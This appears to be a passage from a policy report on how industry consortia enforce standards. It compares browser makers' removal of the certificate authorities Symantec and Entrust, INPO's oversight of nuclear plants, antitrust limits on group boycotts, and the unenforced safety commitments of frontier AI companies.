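| Meta and RE100 | Gas power for AI data centres | Loss of membership | Meta left | Meta | Use of the pledge in its publicity |

No consortium's board started proceedings against a member in any of these cases. The only company forced out lost its place because an outside group complained and outside judges ruled against it.

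These cases are very unrepresentative, though. They are public because a company announced its departure, a journalist investigated or a campaign group published its complaint. Private notices and special reviews don't become public in these ways. If a consortium corrects 19 companies' breaches in private and a twentieth company leaves, outsiders see only the failure.

The number of known cases can't show how often these bodies succeed, because a consortium that never confronts its members has the same empty public record as one that corrects every breach in private. DIGI's subcommittee avoided some of this ambiguity by publishing both its decision to dismiss the complaint against Meta and its decision to remove X.

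## Where exclusion has worked: web certificates and nuclear power

X could carry on its business much as before without its voluntary schemes. But a company that issues website certificates depends on the main browsers, because its product stops working if they no longer trust it. Browser makers have withdrawn that trust several times. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that inspects US nuclear plants, also has real influence, though its influence is hard to separate from the government regulator's.

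### What a certificate authority does

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. A certificate authority, usually a company, vouches for the bank.

1. The bank creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one secret and sends the other to the authority along with its domain name.
2. The authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking it to publish a code there.
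3. The authority signs a certificate that links the domain to the bank's public key.
4. When a customer visits, the browser checks the signature and looks for the authority in its root store, the list of authorities it trusts.
5. If the authority isn't on the list, the browser shows a full-page warning instead of the website.

Any authority on the list can normally issue a certificate for any domain, so a careless one can help a criminal impersonate a bank that has never been its customer.

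### Who writes the rules and who punishes

Certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, the Baseline Requirements, in the CA/Browser Forum. Under its bylaws, the forum has "no regulatory or industry powers over its members", so it can't punish them. Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft impose the penalties, and each decides for itself which authorities its browser trusts.

Under Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), a certificate authority must provide users with value that exceeds the risk of keeping it on Chrome's list. Google can remove an authority without proving bad faith or winning the votes of other authorities. At GNI, by contrast, a company keeps its membership unless nine of thirteen board members vote to expel it.

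Browser makers can also impose their own rules. From September 2027, Google will accept from each certificate authority at most two active website roots, the master certificates in its root store. DigiCert, a large authority, scheduled a switch to newer roots for November 2026 to prepare for the limit.

A browser maker mainly decides which certificate authorities to trust and competes with them only marginally. It gains when its users are safe and loses little revenue when an authority goes out of business. Google wasn't completely disinterested, though, when it was preparing to punish the authority Symantec in April 2017. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* records that by then Google and Apple were the last two companies running their own issuing operations under Symantec's roots. The final plan exempted a small number of independently run and audited operations, presumably including theirs.

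### How breaches come to light

Certificate authorities record certificates in public logs that anyone can search by domain, a system called Certificate Transparency. In September 2015 Google learned of a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. SecurityWeek reported that the certificate was in the logs. Chrome had required logging since January of that year for the type of certificate with the strictest identity checks.

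Authorities also have to report their own mistakes in public. Mozilla (2024), the maker of Firefox, listed incidents that were open at some point between October 2023 and February 2024, including 19 involving website certificates that name an organisation, 15 involving email certificates, and 9 in which an authority was late to revoke faulty certificates. Most authorities with such incidents remain trusted by browsers. Outsiders can therefore see that the system catches errors and that many errors don't lead to exclusion. They can't see this at GNI, where all 30 findings were favourable.

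### Symantec, 2015 to 2018

Symantec first said it had issued 23 test certificates without the domain owners' permission. Google found more with a few minutes' work in the logs (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). Symantec looked again and reported another 164 certificates covering 76 domains, plus 2,458 for unregistered domains. Google imposed fairly mild penalties for a first confrontation, telling Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016, explain why it had missed so many, and undergo an outside security audit.

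In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, published more suspicious certificates. They came from CrossCert, a South Korean company and one of four partners that Symantec allowed to approve certificates on its behalf. Mozilla recorded 127 confirmed faulty certificates. The Chrome team wrote in March that the problem had grown to at least 30,000, but that figure appears to cover everything the four partners had issued and Symantec now had to recheck. Many of those certificates may have been sound, but Symantec couldn't show which ones.

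Symantec had relied on annual audits to supervise its partners. One partner, CrossCert, had cut the scope of its audit to save money, and Symantec didn't notice until 2017. Another, Certsuperior, had used an unlicensed auditor before 2016, and a later audit found inadequately trained staff issuing certificates on an insecure network. Mozilla also admitted that it had not objected when Symantec submitted flawed audits of its own for 2015, so even a strict enforcer can evidently overlook problems, at least until an outsider publishes them.

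Symantec was too large to remove overnight. Its certificates had made up more than 30 per cent of all valid ones in January 2015, and they accounted for 42 per cent of the checks Firefox performed. Google warned that sudden removal would produce so many errors that users would learn to ignore security warnings. It also noted that when only one browser distrusts an authority, people tend to blame the browser. Some participants in the public discussion objected that the penalty would fall on thousands of honest website owners. Others replied that nobody could safely trust any certificate from an authority that had failed so often.

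Google's first proposal would have limited new Symantec certificates to nine months and phased out the old ones. In *Google and Mozilla are Deprecating Existing Symantec Certificates* (2017), the security company Qualys judged that this would have paralysed the business. Negotiations led to a different plan, under which another authority would take over Symantec's operations. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) gives the timetable:

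- 1 December 2017: DigiCert takes over issuing, and Chrome will not trust anything that the old systems issue after this date.
- April 2018: Chrome stops trusting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016.
- October 2018: Chrome stops trusting everything from the old systems.

Mozilla adopted a similar timetable for Firefox. Instead of rebuilding the business, Symantec sold it to DigiCert for $950 million in cash and about 30 per cent of DigiCert's shares. It had paid $1.28 billion for the business in 2010, according to eWeek's *Symantec Selling SSL Certificate Business to DigiCert for $950M*. We can't calculate how much the punishment cost Symantec from these figures, because they leave out the value of the shares and the price the business would have fetched if Symantec were still trusted. But Symantec's size only delayed the loss of its place in the market and didn't prevent it.

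### Entrust, 2024

Entrust's downfall began in March 2024, when it found, after a message from Ryan Dickson of Google, that about 26,668 certificates lacked a required link to a policy document. The omission probably endangered nobody. According to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues*, Entrust argued that it had no effect on security and that replacing the certificates would disrupt customers. At first, Entrust kept issuing faulty certificates and declined to revoke the existing ones. It also proposed that the forum drop the requirement.

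The rules gave Entrust five days to revoke the certificates. By 1 May it had revoked 14,736 of them, or 55 per cent, and only 310 of 1,176 in a separate incident. Entrust's customers were part of the reason. In an earlier incident, eight had resisted quick replacement, some because they freeze changes to their systems at the end of the year. Still, an authority that can't replace harmless certificates in five days probably can't replace dangerous ones that quickly either.

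Mozilla considered the original faults relatively minor and thought Entrust's response had made them much worse. It asked for a report on the causes and on why Entrust had not kept promises it made after similar incidents in 2020. Entrust wrote a report and then revised it. In *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, which announced Google's decision, Dickson (2024) found the revised report only superficially better and wrote that some of the violations had been wilful. Mozilla wanted commitments that outsiders could measure, and in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, Wilson (2024) concluded that the new promises were not meaningfully different from the broken ones.

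Meta kept its place in the Australian disinformation code after taking part in the process and offering a modest correction. The browser makers removed Entrust even though it also took part, admitted mistakes and offered a plan. They had a record of Entrust's earlier promises and could check in public whether it had kept them.

Google announced its decision on 27 June 2024 and eventually set the cutoff at 11 November. Mozilla followed on 31 July with a cutoff of 30 November. SSLMate's *Entrust Distrust More Disruptive Than Intended* explains that certificates issued before the cutoff continued to work until they expired, which took at most 398 days. The penalty therefore fell mainly on Entrust's future sales, and its customers had time to find another supplier. Google dated each certificate by its timestamp from the public logs, so Entrust couldn't evade the cutoff by backdating.

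Entrust arranged to check applicants' identities for another authority, SSL.com, which would issue the certificates and be responsible for any faults. In January 2025, Entrust announced that it was selling its public certificate business to Sectigo, a competitor (Entrust, 2025). Entrust completed the transfer that September and no longer offers public certificates.

### Removals since Entrust

On 30 May 2025 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from two more authorities, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) cites a pattern of concerning behaviour over the previous year; for Entrust, the period was more than six years. Mozilla removed several root certificates in April 2026, but Wilson (2026), in *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)*, describes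 this as routine maintenance.

| Authority | Google's notice | Certificates already issued | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec | About 19 months from first proposal to full removal | Customers had to replace them | Sold the business to DigiCert |
| Entrust | About four and a half months | Worked until they expired | Sold the business to Sectigo |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | Two months | Worked until they expired | Chrome trusts no new certificates by default |

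The notice periods became shorter partly because the later targets were smaller. Sparing existing certificates probably helped too. Enforcers hesitate to use a penalty that hurts thousands of bystanders, so a narrower penalty can be a more credible threat.

If compliance costs 10, as in the earlier example, but browsers' trust is worth 200 to an authority, punishing one cheat in 20 is enough to cancel the gain from cheating. Yet Symantec and Entrust both kept breaking the rules for years. They may have thought removal unlikely, especially Entrust, which had kept browsers' trust in 2020 by making promises. They also faced immediate and certain complaints from customers about replacing certificates. Browser makers have shown that they can remove a failing authority, but it is much harder to say how many breaches the threat of removal prevents, because no comparable group of authorities operates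 without it.

### INPO after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. Every US company that operates a nuclear power plant belongs to INPO.

*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's standard study of INPO, takes its title from the utilities' belief that a serious accident at any plant could close all the others, through public anger or new regulation. Chemical companies had a similar reason to worry about one another after Bhopal, but Responsible Care had no inspectors comparable to INPO's.

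INPO sends a team to each plant, including engineers on loan from other utilities. The team watches people at work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards and presents its findings to the company's chief executive. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It shares the ratings with the chief executives but not with the public. Rees describes an annual conference at which INPO's president showed them how every company's plants had scored. An executive whose plant had scored poorly had to sit among people whose own businesses depended on that plant's safety.

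Insurance adds financial pressure. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities own jointly, insures them against damage to their plants. In 1984 it made Philadelphia Electric's insurance conditional on NEIL receiving every INPO evaluation of the company's reactors. Federal rules require reactor owners to carry property insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants and can shut them down, backs up both INPO and the insurer.

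### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In a confidential letter to a committee of the company's board, INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted how INPO had tried to change the company. The letter became public after the company's president sent a copy to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

In December 1984, INPO found that the plant's performance was declining and told the chief executive. A year later, Pate wrote that standards were "unacceptably low", and INPO gave the plant its lowest rating. Managers were defensive at the meeting that followed, so INPO sent a special letter. It made a follow-up visit in April 1986, and Pate met privately with the two top executives. INPO re-evaluated the plant early, in October, and raised its rating to 4.

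The regulator was having little more success. The NRC fined Philadelphia Electric in June 1986 over operators' errors, and senior NRC officials met with the company's chief executive. Late that year the company hired six engineers from General Electric to make the operators more professional. The engineers reported misconduct to management without result, then went to the NRC.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. The NRC explained in its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) that it no longer had reasonable assurance of safe operation, partly because control room operators had been inattentive. Witnesses interviewed in the company's internal investigation described operators playing video games and throwing paper balls in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

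INPO inspected Peach Bottom three times in the 28 months before the shutdown, and made an extra visit, without discovering that night-shift staff were sleeping on duty. Inspectors will rarely catch this on visits arranged in advance. INPO had correctly identified weak supervision and low standards, but it lacked the power to correct them. The insurer was also entitled to the evaluation reports, but Pate's chronology mentions no action by the insurer.

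INPO had more influence after the shutdown. Management blamed the operators and presented a recovery plan that left most of the corporate leadership in place. INPO told the board's committee that the causes lay at headquarters and that improvements under the plan probably wouldn't last. In September 1987 INPO again gave the plant the lowest rating. In a letter in January 1988, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". Pate asked the company to give copies of the letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the head of the NRC, so that management could no longer describe the problem differently to each audience.

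Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, about three weeks after the letter, according to a chronology by TMIA, a local campaign group. The company also appointed a new chairman and a new head of nuclear operations, who later briefed the NRC on the recovery. In April 1989, the NRC voted to allow a restart. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the shutdown's cost to the company at about $250 million, including its share of a record $1.25 million fine.

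INPO probably deserves some credit for the change of leadership, because it gave the board an expert account that contradicted management's. But the company was by then losing large sums every month, and only the NRC could end those losses. The same warnings from INPO had achieved much less while the reactors were running.

### Arguments over INPO's secrecy

People who lived near Peach Bottom in early 1986 could not have known that the industry's own inspectors had given the plant the lowest possible rating. Critical Mass, an anti-nuclear project of the consumer group Public Citizen, challenged this kind of secrecy by suing the NRC for its copies of INPO safety reports. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them, reasoning in part that companies might otherwise stop volunteering such information.

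Secrecy has a purpose here because INPO's teams depend on conversations with operators and managers, who may say less if their words could appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Certificate authorities can work in the open because a faulty certificate leaves a record that anyone can examine without their cooperation, while an operator who falls asleep on the job leaves no such record. INPO could still publish each plant's score and keep the interviews confidential, though managers would then have more reason to argue with the inspectors.

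It is also hard to measure how much INPO has improved safety. US reactors had far fewer unplanned shutdowns by the 1990s than in the early 1980s, but the NRC had also tightened its oversight after Three Mile Island. Since every operator belongs to INPO, researchers can't compare members with non-members as they did for Responsible Care. INPO's inspections also miss some problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had developed over several years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had stopped it.

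After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission recommended a safety institute for offshore drilling, modeled on INPO. Its report, *Deep Water* (2011), cautioned that oil companies compete more directly than nuclear utilities and are more protective of their technology. When INPO began, most utilities had a local monopoly, so one company's engineers could inspect another's plant without gaining a competitive advantage.

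### Which conditions were necessary

| Condition | Web certificates | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Costly exclusion | An authority can't sell certificates that browsers reject | A plant can't run without a licence, and its owner needs insurance |
| Frequent inspection | Public logs and incident reports, with yearly audits | Evaluations about once a year at Peach Bottom, plus extra visits |
| A judge who gains from strictness | Browser makers, who want to protect their users | Utilities that would suffer from one another's accidents |
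| Outside backstop | Browser makers, acting outside the forum | The NRC and the insurer |

If either system worked without one of these conditions, that condition isn't necessary. A condition that both systems met may also be unnecessary, because two successes can share a feature that has nothing to do with their success. Cases of failure help to show which shared features mattered.

The strongest explanation for why exclusion works is that it has serious consequences for the excluded member. Removal from Australia's misinformation code had little effect on X, whereas chemical distributors had to answer to their suppliers. Philadelphia Electric replaced its leadership only after the reactors at its Peach Bottom nuclear plant were shut down.

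Frequent inspection matters less than the table suggests. Yearly audits missed much of what went wrong at Symantec's partners, and INPO's visits missed the sleeping operators. The decisive evidence came from a researcher using public logs and from six engineers who went to the regulator. A consortium needs a reliable source of evidence, but that source could be a public record or a protected channel for employees to report problems, instead of an inspector.

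A judge doesn't have to gain from being strict, since DIGI's subcommittee had no obvious stake in removing X. It is probably enough that the judge loses little by being strict, which wasn't true of GIFCT's board because it had staff cuts of its own to defend. INPO's members stood to gain from pressing Philadelphia Electric, but the company changed only after a shutdown, so having a judge who stands to gain isn't sufficient either.

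Both systems had an outside backstop, but it didn't have to be a government. No regulator ordered Google or Mozilla to remove Symantec or Entrust. They could act because they controlled whether their browsers trusted a certificate authority's certificates, which the authorities needed, and because a vote in the forum couldn't stop them. Proposals to copy either system for AI therefore depend on finding someone in a similar position, which might be a cloud provider, an insurer or a large customer.

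Such a gatekeeper also needs oversight. The browser makers publish their reasons and discuss many decisions in public, but a certificate authority that disagrees has no independent panel to appeal to. Google can remove a dangerous authority within months, and it could use the same power to remove a harmless one that had become inconvenient.

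## Antitrust law and lawsuits by excluded companies

Google and Mozilla separately decided to stop trusting Entrust's certificates. If they had agreed to do it together, Entrust could have argued that the agreement itself was illegal. Competitors who jointly punish a company for being unsafe may also be getting rid of a rival, and a judge can't easily tell which they intended.

In the US, the main rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An injured company can sue without waiting for a regulator and, if it wins, collects three times its losses. If a video platform proved that its expulsion from GIFCT was illegal and cost it $20 million in advertising revenue, GIFCT would owe it $60 million, more than 18 times what GIFCT spent in 2025. Even a 5 per cent chance of that outcome has an expected cost of $3 million, before legal fees.

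### When a US court condemns a boycott

In a group boycott, competitors agree not to deal with another company. US courts treat some boycotts as illegal *per se*, which means defendants can't justify them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge the rest under the rule of reason, which weighs harm to competition against benefits. Under this rule, the excluded company has to show that the boycott harmed competition, not only its own business.

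In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the exchange's decision to cut off a nonmember's private telephone lines to its members. Harold Silver ran two small securities firms in Dallas that didn't belong to the exchange. One of them got prices instantly through private lines to the trading desks of ten member firms. In February 1959 the exchange told its members to disconnect Silver's lines. It gave him no warning and refused to explain, even after he travelled to New York to ask. By Silver's account, one of his firms soon stopped operating.

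The Court held that withholding a service Silver's firms needed in order to compete would normally be illegal per se, because the exchange and its members had acted together. This counted as joint action even though the members had only promised, on joining, to obey the exchange's directives in general. The exchange's best defence was a 1934 law that required exchanges to regulate themselves. The Court accepted that this law could excuse some restraints, but not this one, because the exchange had refused to tell Silver the charges or hear a reply.

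*Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) concerned a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office supply retailers. In 1978 it expelled Pacific Stationery, a member for 20 years, without notice, a hearing or an explanation. The cooperative later said Pacific had failed to report a change of ownership. Pacific believed the real reason was its wholesale business. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the same prices, but it lost a yearly rebate, worth about $10,000 in its last year as a member.

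An appeals court had found the expulsion illegal per se because Pacific got no hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed because antitrust law doesn't require joint ventures to hold hearings. It ruled that such an expulsion is illegal per se only if the cooperative has market power or exclusive access to something essential for effective competition. Pacific had shown neither, so the rule of reason applied.

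The New York Stock Exchange needed a fair procedure because it was claiming the protection of another statute. GIFCT, GNI and DTSP have no such statute to rely on, so a hearing wouldn't make an illegal boycott legal, but it would still be useful evidence. The Court said in 1985 that it might be more troubled if the cooperative had invented its reason to punish Pacific for competing. A consortium that gave notice, stated its reasons and listened to the answer could more easily rebut such an accusation.

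The market power test makes enforcement hard to design, because the penalties that deter best also carry the most legal risk. The more a company needs what expulsion takes away, the more its position resembles Silver's. Expulsion from GNI would probably survive a lawsuit, since companies can compete without being members. Exclusion from GIFCT's hash-sharing database is a harder case, because a small platform can still moderate without it, but not as well. The legal risk would grow if advertisers or app stores began to require GIFCT membership.

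Browser makers would take an even greater legal risk if they jointly decided to reject a certificate authority. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, so companies that decide separately mostly avoid it, although a dominant company acting alone can still face a monopolisation claim.

### Standards and exclusion in EU law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Companies can defend an agreement by showing that it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and doesn't eliminate it. Unlike in the US, they can in principle raise this defence for any agreement, but it rarely works for a plain restriction on output.

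Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard normally raises no antitrust problem if anyone affected can help write it, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and access is available on fair and non-discriminatory terms. DTSP's framework is voluntary and free to download, so it probably meets these conditions. If a consortium punishes non-compliance, its standard is not voluntary and needs a closer assessment. The rules for sustainability standards are looser and allow a standard to bind the companies that adopt it. The Commission's definition of sustainability includes human rights, but nobody has tested whether it extends to AI safety.

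EU judges also give procedure more weight than the US Supreme Court did in 1985. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the International Skating Union, which had threatened to ban speed skaters who entered events it hadn't approved. Under the ruling, a body with that much power over a market needs transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria and proportionate penalties. Most consortia would have less to fear, because the union controlled access to the sport's most important competitions. But a consortium that became essential in Europe could not expel a member the way the stationers expelled Pacific.

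### X's suit against its advertisers

The World Federation of Advertisers launched the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019. GARM drew up common definitions of harmful content, which advertisers could use to decide where not to place their advertisements. Many large advertisers cut their spending on Twitter (now X) after Musk bought it. In August 2024 X sued the federation and several companies, alleging that they had used GARM to organise a boycott that cost the platform billions of dollars.

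GARM closed two days later, saying it couldn't afford to fight the case (Webster, 2024, *The 'ad cartel' Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down*). The lawsuit may not have been the only reason, since a US House committee had accused it of collusion a month earlier.

X lost its lawsuit in March 2026, about 19 months after GARM closed. Judge Jane Boyle found that X had not shown harm of the kind antitrust law covers, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026) reports that lost revenue and lower advertising prices were not enough. X would have had to allege that the boycott helped, or was meant to help, a competing social media company "corner the supply market for online advertising space", according to the order as quoted in LegalReader's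 *Federal Court Dismisses Twitter Lawsuit Against Jaded Advertisers* (2026).

TechSpot reports that the judge dismissed X's case with prejudice, so X can't file the same claims again, though that alone doesn't rule out an appeal. The court also dismissed a similar suit brought in the same district by Rumble, a video platform. JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company’s antitrust lawsuit* reports that this dismissal was without prejudice, so Rumble can refile.

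Judge Boyle ruled that X's allegations, even if true, didn't amount to an antitrust claim, so no court decided whether the advertisers had coordinated. But GARM no longer existed by then, and the ruling didn't revive it, so X still got much of what it would have gained by winning. A consortium with a small budget has to consider whether it can survive a lawsuit, even one it would eventually win.

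The ruling also protects GIFCT less than it might seem to. Advertisers are X's customers and had little to gain from helping one platform defeat another, whereas Meta and YouTube compete with X for advertising. If they had voted to expel X from GIFCT, X could have alleged that its competitors benefited, which was missing from its case against the advertisers. X would still have had to show that the expulsion harmed competition.

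The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, has also acted against advertising boycotts. In June 2025 it agreed to let the advertising group Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic on condition that Omnicom not join agreements to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political views. Individual clients can still choose where to advertise. The FTC also demanded documents from Media Matters, a campaign group that had reported on advertisements next to extremist posts on X. In August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked the demand because it was probably retaliation for the group's speech. The FTC's actions gave companies another reason to avoid a shared safety standard for advertisers, though neither case settled whether such a standard is lawful.

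### The subscribers' suit against AI companies

Customers can also sue over the shared standard itself, even if every company keeps to it. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, which would make a subscription worth less.

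The dispute began on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay arguing that companies should slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk all responded favourably in public the same day. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. They don't object to any company slowing down by itself.

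Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, found that the complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements. It contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. In one of the statements, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. His statement is probably more useful to the subscribers who are suing than the friendly replies, because endorsing an idea isn't committing to it. But companies can work together on safety tests without agreeing on how fast to build models. The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something, which is hard when each company keeps releasing better models.

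The case is at an early stage, and no ruling had been reported by early December 2026. It may already discourage companies from asking for legal permission. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which the plaintiffs cite as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk. As evidence that the companies went ahead anyway, they cite Altman's answer that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work.

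### Whether safety work needs a waiver

Amodei and Altman may both be right, because safety cooperation covers very different activities. Comparing methods for detecting a dangerous capability doesn't reduce what two companies sell. An agreement to stop training or releasing models is much riskier legally. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could see a joint pause as a restriction on output, which is normally illegal per se, like price-fixing.

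A rule that restricts competition might break antitrust law even if it is meant to improve safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association's ban on members bidding against each other on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient in a case about AI, whose risks could be catastrophic and fall on people who never bought the product. Even so, a company's lawyers may want to avoid the years of litigation it could take to settle the question.

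Felstead compares three ways to arrange a pause. If each company decides for itself, under public pressure, the legal risk is low because there is no agreement. A formal pact among the companies carries the most risk. The middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would test models and order pauses. This is easier to defend than a pact, but if one company's failed test also stops its competitors, a court may still see a joint restriction. Verification and penalties make a pause more credible, but they also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

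Politicians and regulators have shown little interest in an antitrust exemption. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would support one. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to limit development together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, not just conversations. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse.

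Most antitrust specialists also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) quotes experts the Chamber asked about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of AI capabilities. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. One warned that industries had often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another cited the engineers' case to argue that agencies and courts shouldn't offset harm to competition with benefits of a different kind. If judges agree, a consortium will need to show that its standard improves products or helps customers compare them, not just that it protects the public.

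The antitrust agencies withdrew their old guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, requested safe harbours, which are defined activities that the agencies would not challenge, for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Andreessen Horowitz's *a16z Response to the FTC DOJ Request for Comment* (2026) supported safe harbours for evaluating models and sharing information about misuse. But the firm, which invests in AI start-ups, wanted the agencies to remain highly suspicious when companies exchange plans for future output and innovation.

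A federal agency can promise in its guidance not to sue, but it can't stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing, a limit the waiver debate often overlooks. Companies need a statute for stronger protection. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Under one existing law, companies that register a joint research venture are liable only for actual damages instead of triple damages, which might suit shared testing. Another, the Defense Production Act, lets the president authorise voluntary agreements for national defence and gives companies that follow them a defence in antitrust cases. Using the Act this way would require support from an administration that has so far opposed a slowdown.

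### Reducing the risk and what it costs

| Design choice | How it lowers the legal risk | What the consortium gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Objective criteria, published in advance | Members can't easily invent a reason to remove a rival | Power to punish unforeseen conduct, or bad faith within the rules |
| Notice, written reasons and an appeal | The record shows that safety was the motive | Speed and some confidentiality |
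| An independent judge | Competitors don't decide a rival's case | Members' control and some of their expertise |
| Access to essential tools for non-members on fair terms | An expelled company can still compete | Much of the threat behind expulsion |
| No agreement on output or release dates | The consortium avoids a type of agreement that courts readily condemn | Power to enforce a joint pause |

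The first three would be worth having even if there were no legal risk. The procedures can be quick, as DIGI's removal of X showed, and the Supreme Court suggested in Silver's case that the exchange could hold its hearing in private. An independent judge offers less legal protection than it may seem to, because a court can still treat the penalty as the members' joint action if they agreed in advance to carry out the judge's decisions.

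Opening tools to non-members weakens expulsion as a penalty. If an expelled platform could keep using GIFCT's database for a reasonable fee, it would lose little except the right to call itself a member. A consortium could limit this access to tools that a company can't compete without, and continue to withhold research, advice and a vote.

Frontier AI companies could enforce many safety commitments without agreeing on release dates. They could require every member to test a model before release and publish the results, but let each company choose its own date. A rule against releasing a model that fails a test carries more antitrust risk because it restricts output. It would probably be easier to defend if it applied only to the model that failed and did not stop competitors from releasing theirs.

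A consortium might also hope that insurers or cloud providers will punish a member on its behalf. The Supreme Court noted in 1985 that many of the boycotts it had condemned involved competitors persuading or coercing suppliers or customers to cut off a rival. A consortium is therefore safer if it publishes its finding and lets each of these companies decide separately how to respond, though some may do nothing.

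## What frontier AI companies have promised and who can enforce it

Since 2023, frontier AI companies have agreed to five sets of shared safety promises, and most also publish their own safety policies. None of these documents contains a penalty. Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the EU have started to add penalties through legislation. The American laws do this mostly by requiring companies to follow what they have published.

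### The White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test new models before release for dangers such as helping users make biological weapons, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and to report publicly on each significant new model. The promises cover models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other leading models of mid-2023, which now includes every leading model.

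A missing report would obviously breach the commitments, but a company could run a poor test without clearly breaching them, because they set no minimum standard for who does the testing or how long it takes. The administration appointed nobody to check the reports or the tests, and it left office in January 2025. The companies had also said that the commitments would last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. A company that wanted to drop them could argue that this has now happened, and it would have no membership to resign.

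### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies support, is the AI industry's closest equivalent to GIFCT. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. *Our mission* lists the Forum's tasks as identifying best practices, advancing the science of safety, and helping companies, governments and researchers share information, and does not include policing members.

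The Forum's membership criteria are stricter than GIFCT's in some ways. An applicant must show that it can build or deploy frontier models. It must also publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing their risks, support outside evaluations, and have safety reviews that "may lead to the delay or suspension" of a release. Because of the word "may", a company that has never delayed a release can still meet that last condition. An outsider could easily check whether the guidelines are still online. Members must also commit to at least three years of financial support, which could discourage them from leaving early, but only if the Forum can collect the remaining money.

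These criteria all concern admission. They include no procedure for suspending or expelling a member and don't name anyone to judge whether a member still qualifies. The Forum's bylaws may do so, but as with DTSP, an unpublished penalty does little to reassure outsiders.

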